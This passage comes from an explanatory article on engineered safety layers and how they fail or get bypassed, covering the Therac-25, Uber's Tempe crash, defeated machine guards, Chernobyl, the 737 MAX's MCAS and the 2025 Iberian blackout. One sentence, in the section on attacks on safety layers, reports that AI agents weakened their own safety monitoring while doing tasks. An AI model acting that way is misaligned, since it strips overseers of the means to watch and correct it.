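The Therac-25 had a shutdown for excessive radiation, but it needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Emergency braking systems can have the same kind of delay, but in the Therac-25 it was long enough for a lethal dose. The radiation also overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed an underdose for the first Tyler patient. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed, which fired the beam again.

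Leveson and Turner's account gives these details for the six patients. A normal single dose is about 200 rads.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, but lower than in 1987 | survived with minor disability |
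| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 | died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

The 1987 overdose had a different cause, an error in the software check that had replaced an interlock. During setup, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable and checked the turntable only when the variable was not zero. The variable could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. AECL corrected the error by giving the variable a fixed value.

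### What the older interlocks had been doing

The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison, because its software contained the same fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. The University of Chicago used one to train radiation therapists. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that this happened when students edited the screen in particular ways, and he traced it to the same bug. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's circuits had stopped the beam from coming on.

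The Therac-20's hardware interlocks had also hidden the fault. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 for the Therac-25's electron mode. Those routines seemed to have been used safely for years, but that record was partly due to the interlocks. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared the code until after the accidents.

After the Hamilton overdose, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable, and in November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL didn't, and four of the six overdoses happened after that request. It had instead modified the switches that sensed the turntable's position and told hospitals that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later cited that claim as one reason they hadn't suspected an overdose in 1985.

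A turntable sensor could have prevented the 1987 accident, but perhaps not the ones at Tyler, where the turntable's position matched the settings on the screen. The final repair plan of July 1987 included both a turntable sensor and a more general protection, the hardware single-pulse shutdown. This separate circuit measured the radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse above a fixed threshold. It did not depend on the software, and only administrative staff could reset it.

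Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain it had found every software fault that might cause a wrong dose, but that he was confident the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Simplex is based on the same reasoning. AECL had made this reasoning impossible by putting the controller and its checks in one program.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed 30 years of changes and concluded that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Where they kept a hardware backup, software often controlled it. Leveson gives no counts, so the article is better evidence that the practice persists than of how common it is.

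A safety layer can be software, as the decision module in Simplex and most of Auto GCAS are. But AECL's checks had memory, timing and programming habits in common with the code they were checking, which Sha's protection condition is meant to rule out. Leveson also argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from wrong requirements, not coding errors, so even a perfectly coded replacement for an interlock may check the wrong thing.

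### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's software could brake by itself, but its designers had restricted what it could do in an emergency.

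The US accident investigators published the car's own records in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They show that the car detected the woman in plenty of time:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The laser sensor detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
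| 4.2 | 44.8 | The software classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path; steering round is no longer possible, and a one-second ban on emergency braking begins |
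| 0.2 | 40.5 | The ban ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's previous positions, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. It also couldn't represent a pedestrian trying to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators were trained to watch for people doing this.

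### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a deceleration that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then delayed braking for one second. During this time, the software could check whether the danger was real and look for another path, and the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

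If the danger remained after one second, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, although a slower impact is less likely to kill.

The car was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered as much as the one-second wait. The limit was 5 metres per second squared each second, so even without the wait, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum, and the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber dropped the wait and raised the limit to 20. By the same calculation, the two changes would have reduced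 the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated its own system in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

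Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, a generous assumption at night. Its figures also look optimistic beside the system's specifications. NTSB reports that the system could protect pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun. It could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which would leave a car travelling at 43 mph still going 15 mph.

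Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, independently repeated the crash on a closed course with the same car model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concludes that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. That seems about right, because emergency braking fails to prevent many crashes in ordinary cars.

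### The reasons for switching it off

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems.

Radar interference could have caused both missed obstacles and false braking, which justified keeping the two systems apart until it was fixed. Uber solved the problem by moving its radars to another frequency, and by December 2018, nine months after the crash, it was testing with Volvo's braking switched on. The interference did not justify driving on public roads in the meantime without an equivalent protection.

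The brake module is a more serious objection, because engineers can't predict what a car will do if it receives two conflicting commands and has no priority rule. A priority rule also lets a safety layer override the main controller, even in the first Roomba. Uber's engineers had no such rule, so they had to choose one system, and they chose the experimental one. Uber and Volvo later agreed on a rule that gives priority to one system or the other depending on the circumstances.

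Uber said it used the one-second wait because it feared false alarms, a reasonable concern for a system still in development. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times, though those crashes may have had causes other than false braking. The NTSB accepts that briefly delaying a command can make technical sense, and objects mainly to combining the delay with not braking when braking could only make a crash less severe.

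Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the wait, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would have behaved at 45 mph. Keeping to 25 mph from the start would have been a better way to deal with false alarms, since the car would have needed only a third of the distance to stop.

These decisions left the operator in the driver's seat as the last protection. Uber had also removed a second person from its cars in autumn 2017, about five months before the crash. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

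But the NTSB also points out that people are very poor at watching a system that rarely fails, and that they get worse as it improves. Removing any one layer might have been defensible if the others had stayed. Together, these decisions made the car depend on one person's attention, and Uber rarely looked at the videos that would have shown how unreliable that attention was.

### How often workers defeat machine guards

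Few people turn off a safety layer on a self-driving car, but people often defeat the guards on factory machines. Many machines have an interlocked guard, a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. Workers can bypass the switch or remove the guard.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, made the first systematic attempt in Germany to find out how often workers defeat protective devices. They surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 defeated machines in detail. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, report that the experts thought workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. An announcement on DGUV's website applies the combined figure of 37% to machines instead of devices, which is a different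 measure because a machine can have several protective devices and only one of them defeated.

DGUV repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 with 839 people, most of them safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* puts the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2%, and the share with permanently defeated safeguards at 10%. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because the machine can injure someone who doesn't know about the bypass.

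The fall from 37% to 27% may not be an improvement, because the earlier figures came from metalworking companies and the later survey covered many industries. That survey found defeated safeguards on 39.6% of machines in woodworking and metalworking. Most respondents nevertheless believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years.

Both surveys rely on estimates by safety staff, and the answers varied widely. The later one recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, which probably attracted those who already cared about the problem. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the practice would still be common if the true figures were half those reported. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, reports that the practice causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

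### Why they do it

People defeat safeguards mostly for practical reasons. In DGUV's survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, and just over half named setting up and repairing the machine. These jobs require someone to see the machine moving, often from close by, which is impossible if a guard stops it whenever the door opens. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines were designed with operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard.

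Workers also save time by defeating safeguards, and they see less danger in it than inspectors do. When Lüken and colleagues asked operators and inspectors to rate the hazard of the same machines with defeated safeguards, the operators gave significantly lower ratings. A worker who has bypassed a guard many times without injury has some reason to think this is safe, but a hazard that injures someone once in every thousand uses will look harmless to most of the people who take the risk.

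About half of DGUV's respondents had seen a case in which a manager knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, people had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. In those workplaces, 37% of respondents reported an accident resulting from it, compared with 18% elsewhere. Tolerance probably encourages people to defeat safeguards, but the causation may partly run the other way, because managers may stop enforcing a rule that makes a badly designed machine unusable. One respondent in five had seen the manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard, usually while installing or testing the machine.

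How often people defeat a guard depends heavily on its type. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, while 15% said so of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. A light barrier doesn't have to be opened and closed, so it gets in the way less.

### When someone attacks the safety layer

Unlike workers who defeat a guard to get a job done, an attacker may want people to be hurt. In 2017, intruders placed malware called Triton on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the process, and they shut the plant down if conditions become dangerous. Someone who can reprogram them could disable this protection while the plant appears to run normally.

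Staff discovered the intrusion because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Stopping on a fault, as an emergency stop circuit does, therefore also helped against an attack, but only because the malware caused a detectable fault. The controllers also had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

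The upper controller may also interfere with its own supervision. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

### Making removal less tempting

The most useful way to prevent ordinary bypassing is to remove the reason for it. Designers can give a machine a special mode for setup and troubleshooting, in which it moves slowly with the guard open and only while the worker holds down a control. The worker can then see the process without defeating the safeguard. Auto GCAS similarly avoids giving pilots a reason to bypass it by not interfering with normal flying. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a way for companies to find such problems in advance. They list the incentives to bypass each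 safeguard, mark each incentive as slight or significant, and deal with the significant ones first.

Designers can also make interlocks harder to bypass. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current standard for interlocks on guards, includes guidance on preventing foreseeable ways of defeating them. The trade magazine SHP lists measures from the previous edition, including putting the switch out of reach and using coded parts so that a spare one won't operate it. These measures stop a casual bypass, but a maintenance worker with tools and a strong reason can usually find another way, so they work best on machines that people have little reason to tamper with.

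A removed layer should also be easy to notice. SHP mentions regular automatic tests that reveal a defeated interlock. Leveson describes modern safety-critical systems that let an operator turn off alarms without leaving any indication for the next person. She suggests a general rule that it should be easy to reach a safe state and hard to leave it. The Therac-25 broke this rule by letting operators restart the beam after a fault with a single key. AECL's final repairs made operators re-enter the whole treatment after any fault in the dose measurements.

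In DGUV's survey, the most popular remedy was "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a part of the machine. These could reduce needless stops, and with them the temptation to bypass the safeguard. But they replace a switch that an engineer can check in minutes with software that may need as much checking as the controller above it. A light barrier is the better choice where it would be convenient enough.

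Engineers who have to remove a safety layer can reduce the danger first. A machine's slow set-up mode does this, and Uber could have done it by driving more slowly. On the Create 3 robot, however, switching off the safety features also raises the top speed. Engineers can also put a substitute in place beforehand. The EBR-II engineers kept a special scram ready during their tests in April 1986, but operators at Chernobyl disabled several automatic trips for a test later that month.

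None of this will stop an attacker, or an upper controller whose task the layer obstructs. To protect against these, the layer's program and settings must be kept where neither the controller nor the network can change them, such as in a hardware circuit like the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit, or behind a key switch that staff remember to turn back. Engineers still need a way to switch the layer off, because a faulty sensor can make it cause an accident.

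## Accidents caused by protective systems

On 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the reactor's emergency shutdown button. Nine seconds later, an alarm showed that fuel channels were bursting. The shutdown system could override the operators and the automatic controls, as a safety layer should. But it increased the reactor's power, which its designers had assumed it would reduce, and no instrument in the control room warned that this would happen.

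### How the shutdown rods worked

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a core 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. Graphite blocks slow the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. This is roughly the reverse of EBR-II, where heat slowed the reaction.

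*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers that includes two Soviet investigations, puts the reactivity added by losing all the water at 4 to 5 times β for a core in regular use. β is the share of neutrons that appear only after a delay. Once reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without those neutrons, too fast for any rod to stop.

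Operators controlled the reaction with neutron-absorbing rods, most of which entered the core from above. Most rods had a graphite section 4.5 metres long, called a displacer, hanging beneath the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite replaced water in the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased the difference in absorption between a raised rod and a lowered one.

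When a control rod was fully raised, its graphite displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. During a shutdown, the absorber entered at the top and slowed the reaction there, while the displacer pushed water out of the bottom and sped up the reaction there.

The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second and took 18 seconds to insert fully. The graphite pushed out the lower water in about 3 seconds, but the absorber took almost 9 to reach the middle of the core.

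### Why the top of the core did not slow the bottom

In a small reactor, a neutron absorber at the top slows the whole reaction. The RBMK's core was so large that distant parts barely influenced each other. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the middle of the core also contained a lot of xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a cut in power. According to the IAEA, the upper and lower halves were running almost as separate reactors.

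A toy model shows what this can do. Suppose the upper half produces 60% of the power and dies away as e^(−t), while the lower half produces 40% and grows as e^t, with t in seconds. The total is

0.6e^(−t) + 0.4e^t.

Power dips by 2% in the first fifth of a second, then climbs to eight times its starting value by the third second. The rates are invented, but Chernobyl's power recorder did show a small decrease and then an increase.

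Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, calculated the effect of inserting the control rods in a block of seven fuel channels and two rod channels. They compared k∞, the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before, ignoring leakage. Without xenon, starting to insert the rods lowered k∞ from 1.2509 to 1.2466. With xenon in the upper half, the same movement raised it from 1.2370 to 1.2419. The calculation shows that the same rod movement could slow the reaction or speed it up, depending on the xenon, but nine channels are too few to show how large the surge in the real core was.

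The effect of a shutdown also depended on how many rods were already in the core. Operators measured this with the operating reactivity margin, the absorption still available from inserted rods, expressed as a number of standard rods. One of the Soviet investigations found that a shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods reduced reactivity strongly. At 15 rods, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds, and at 7 rods, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

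The rules set a minimum of 15. Operators believed the limit was there to help them keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it.

### The night of the test

The accident happened during a test of another safety feature. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, until the diesel generators started. The table uses the times given in the Soviet investigations.

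| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power; the margin is 31 rods |
| 14:00 | Operators isolate the emergency cooling system; the grid controller asks them to postpone the test |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the power reduction; the margin is 26 rods |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts; operators withdraw rods to raise it |
| 01:03 | Power settles at 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power; the test plan called for 700 |
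| 01:22:30 | The computer stores data from which investigators later calculate a margin of about 8 rods |
| 01:23:04 | Steam to the turbine stops, and four of the eight main pumps begin to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal that power is too high and rising too fast |
| 01:23:47 | Flow from the other four pumps drops by 40% |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm signals rising pressure around the core, a sign of burst fuel channels |
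| 01:24 | Operators feel severe shocks; the rods stop before reaching the bottom |

The vessel around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst channels. More than that would lift its 2,000-tonne cover, tearing the remaining channels and jamming the rods. The Soviet investigators concluded that the rods were only about halfway in when they stuck.

### The protections that operators had disabled

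At Chernobyl, operators could bypass an automatic shutdown signal by connecting a wire between two accessible terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it. Soviet officials told the IAEA in 1986 that such bypasses were a major cause of the accident. By 1992, the IAEA's advisers no longer believed this about most of the bypasses.

At Chernobyl, operators had bypassed a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the last turbine stopped. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 1986 that this shutdown "would have saved the reactor", but they now think it might have caused the explosion earlier. It would have inserted the same rods into the same core, 36 seconds before the actual shutdown attempt. The procedures also required operators to block the signal at low power.

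The emergency cooling system was off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power. The chief engineer had authorised switching it off for the test, but not for such a long delay. The IAEA considers this evidence of a poor attitude to safety but does not think it affected the accident. According to an account of the operators' side in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the explosion would have destroyed the system anyway and left nothing for it to cool.

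The more serious gap was that no alarm or automatic shutdown responded to a low margin. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. An automatic shutdown at a margin of 15 rods would have acted while the rods still reduced reactivity, though only weakly at first.

### The warnings before the accident

Engineers had discovered the rod effect in late 1983, more than two years before the accident. They measured it while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but did not make them. The IAEA attributes the failure to act to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

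The designer also suggested a limit of 150 fully raised rods, with the others inserted at least half a metre. No plant adopted this limit, and the Soviet investigators calculated that it would have been too weak because it still allowed a margin as low as 3 to 5 rods.

The reactor had some short rods that entered from below, but the shutdown system didn't move them. In 1977 the chief designer proposed that it should. That might have worked better, because it would have put absorber into the lower core while the graphite was pushing out the water. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl's fourth reactor, never received the change.

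Operators may have seen smaller versions of the surge without recognising them. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that excess-power alarms had sometimes gone off after earlier shutdowns. Staff couldn't explain why power would rise after the rods went in, so they dismissed the alarms as false.

### The rods or the pumps?

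Investigators have disagreed about whether the rods started the surge or only made it worse. In the second explanation, the slowing pumps reduced the flow of water, more of it boiled, and the extra steam started the surge.

The timing supports the explanation that the rods caused the accident. In the 36 seconds between the steam valves closing and the button being pressed, flow fell by only 10 to 15%, and the instruments showed no rise in power. The alarms came three seconds after the button was pressed, about as long as the graphite took to push out the water at the bottom of the core. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, examined 13 possible causes, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, and found that all except the rods contradicted the recorded data.

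Mercier and colleagues say that the sudden stopping of four pumps may also have been the initiating event. But the records show that those pumps slowed gradually and lost their power supply only six seconds after an operator had pressed the button.

The timing of the alarms is a difficulty for the rod explanation. The second Soviet investigation reported that no computer model produced them within three seconds of the button being pressed. Dyatlov replied that the system recorded events only once a second, so the real gap could have been almost four seconds.

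Almost everyone arguing about what started the surge had a stake in the answer. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had jailed over the accident, blamed the designers. The institute that designed the reactor insisted that some disturbance to the cooling must have come first. The IAEA's advisers, who had less at stake, say that nobody knows what started the surge, but that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". That seems right. They add that it hardly matters which came first, and it doesn't matter for judging the shutdown system, because even if falling flow did start the surge, the rods still strengthened it during the only seconds in which they could have helped.

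### Changes to the rods

Within six weeks of the accident, Soviet engineers announced a temporary fix that reset the control rods' upper limit so that raised rods still extended 1.2 metres into the core. They later fitted new rods with longer absorbers and no water beneath the graphite, and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12.

They also added a separate fast system of 24 rods, which removes more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Extra fixed absorbers and richer fuel reduced the effect of boiling. Bypassing the emergency protection now takes two keys, and new rules ban steady operation below 700 megawatts. The new rods no longer push water out of the bottom of the core. With the old rods, safety had depended on operators keeping the core in a suitable state.

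### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A faulty sensor, rather than a person as at Chernobyl, triggered the harmful action on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, the engine casings produced lift and made the nose rise more easily. Certification rules require the force needed to pull the nose up to increase steadily as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing met this requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up, and the pilot was flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

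MCAS was originally designed to activate only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half the tail's full nose-down travel. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, although the aircraft carried two.

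MCAS could also act repeatedly. It stopped if the pilot used the trim switches, which tilt the tail electrically. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the tail again, by up to another 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and begin to correct it within four seconds. MCAS moved the tail at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it 1.1 degrees in that time and the full 2.5 degrees within ten seconds. The original limit would have stopped the movement at 0.6 degrees, however slowly the pilot reacted.

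*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The report lists faulty assumptions about pilots' reactions as one cause of the crashes, along with management failures at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

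### Lion Air flight 610

Indonesian investigators reconstructed the first crash:

1. Mechanics had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew eventually cut off the electric trim and flew on to their destination.
2. On the morning of 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The captain's control column began to shake as they left the ground, a false warning of a stall.
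3. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to raise it again.
4. The crew put the flaps out again, and MCAS stopped. They couldn't know why, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They retracted the flaps, and it resumed.
5. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. Each one undid less than MCAS had just added.
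6. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots that they could cut off the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so the following March, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel almost impossible to turn. With the electric trim off, they had no practical way to raise the nose at that speed. They apparently switched it back on, and MCAS activated once more. All 157 people on board died.

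### Was MCAS a protection system?

Boeing maintained that MCAS was designed to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, not to prevent stalls. On this view, MCAS has little in common with safety layers such as Auto GCAS, which act to prevent an imminent accident, and the crashes are evidence of poor design and certification.

This is a fair description of MCAS's purpose. Boeing didn't give MCAS the redundancy that protection systems normally have, so its failure doesn't show that systems built to that standard would fail in the same way. But MCAS worked like a reactive layer. It moved the tail directly in response to a sensor reading, regardless of altitude or the pilot's intentions, and it kept undoing the pilot's commands.

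The label may even have made the system more dangerous. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", and a single sensor was acceptable for a hazard of that grade. How much checking a layer gets should depend on what it can do to the plant, whatever its designers call it.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can't move the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

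### The Iberian blackout

Protective devices can also cause an accident together when each does roughly what its owner wants. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all mains electricity. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people and left parts of Spain without power for 16 hours. At least seven people died from indirect causes, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

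Solar and wind plants have relays that disconnect them when the grid's voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage their equipment. Disconnection is a safe state for a single plant. But many of these plants were also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy, so when one disconnected, the voltage rose for the others.

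If the plants' relays are set to trip at voltages 1 kilovolt apart and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts, then after one plant disconnects, all the others will too.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the European association of grid operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
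| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Spain's rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in Portugal, but required some generators to stay connected only up to 435, which left almost no margin. Many protection settings also did not meet the requirements. According to Power Magazine, some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

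The grid had its own protective layer, which cuts off customers when there is too little generation. It worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because its designers had planned for falling frequency, not rising voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage.

The relays spread the failure, but they weren't its only cause. ENTSO-E's summary of the investigation, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, blames a combination of factors, including weak voltage control and earlier oscillations in the grid. Operators had damped those oscillations, but in a way that raised the voltage. Shunt reactors could have lowered it, but operators had to connect them by hand, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still unused when the cascade began.

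The panel recommends automatic switching for that equipment, checks on relay settings, and a requirement that small solar plants stay connected through brief surges. It also wants the emergency plans to cover fast voltage changes. These recommendations are voluntary.

### Authority, inputs and overrides

Each of these systems acted in a state that its designers had ruled out or not considered. Inserting rods normally slows a reactor, pushing the nose down helps an aircraft that really is close to a stall, and a grid can usually spare one solar plant. Engineers who test a protective action only in the conditions they expect will find that it works. The RBMK's designers needed to ask whether the reactor could reach a state in which inserting the rods would add reactivity, and by 1983 they knew that it could.

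Better inputs would have helped in some of these cases. Comparing two sensors, for example, would have stopped MCAS on both flights. Better inputs would not have helped at Chernobyl, where the shutdown system correctly registered that someone had pressed the button. A check before the rods moved would have defeated the purpose of an emergency button, so the only good remedy was a rod that worked from every position.

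An override is harder to get right, because a safety layer with final control is dangerous when it is wrong. At Chernobyl, nobody could have reversed the rods within three seconds, even if someone had understood what was happening. The Lion Air captain could override MCAS for only a few seconds at a time. But early tests of Auto GCAS showed that making every layer easy to override doesn't solve the problem either.

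Limiting the layer's authority avoids some of this conflict. If MCAS had kept its limit of 0.6 degrees and acted only once, a false reading would probably have been only a nuisance. A reactor shutdown or ground-collision avoidance system can't be limited this way, because a weak response to a real emergency would be useless. Since these layers need strong authority, their inputs and effects need the most checking.

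A protective layer can also switch itself off when its data look wrong, as Auto GCAS does. This is safe only if the plant can operate without the layer, and engineers have to check that too. The Ariane 501 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance units shut themselves down in response to a software error.

Protective systems are worth having despite these accidents. Reactors around the world have shut down safely in emergencies many times, and Auto GCAS has saved pilots and aircraft. Without overvoltage relays at the Iberian plants, the surge might have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace, and the blackout could have lasted far longer than 16 hours.

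Whether a particular layer is worth having depends on four quantities. Let q be the rate of real emergencies, s the share of them in which the layer prevents an accident, r the rate at which it acts wrongly, and h the share of wrong actions that cause an accident. The layer reduces the number of accidents if

qs > rh.

For a robot vacuum, h is close to zero, so even frequent false alarms do little harm. For MCAS, h was very high. False readings are known to have triggered it on three airline flights, two of which crashed. Boeing's repairs lowered r by comparing two sensors and lowered h by limiting how far MCAS can move the tail. At Chernobyl, s depended on the state of the core, and with only about eight rods' worth of margin left, the shutdown system was more likely to cause an accident than prevent one.

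## Excessive caution and the freezing robot problem

The inequality qs > rh accounts only for accidents, so a layer that kept a delivery robot parked all day would satisfy it, even though the robot would be useless. Standing still can also cause harm. People can trip over a robot that stops suddenly in a crowd, and a car that stops in a junction blocks everyone behind it.

*Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He et al., 2022) reports that the basic safety system on most mobile robots freezes the robot as soon as it detects likely contact with a pedestrian. This is one reason such robots mostly work in places with few people.

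### Why a planner can find every path blocked

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even where a person would usually get through.

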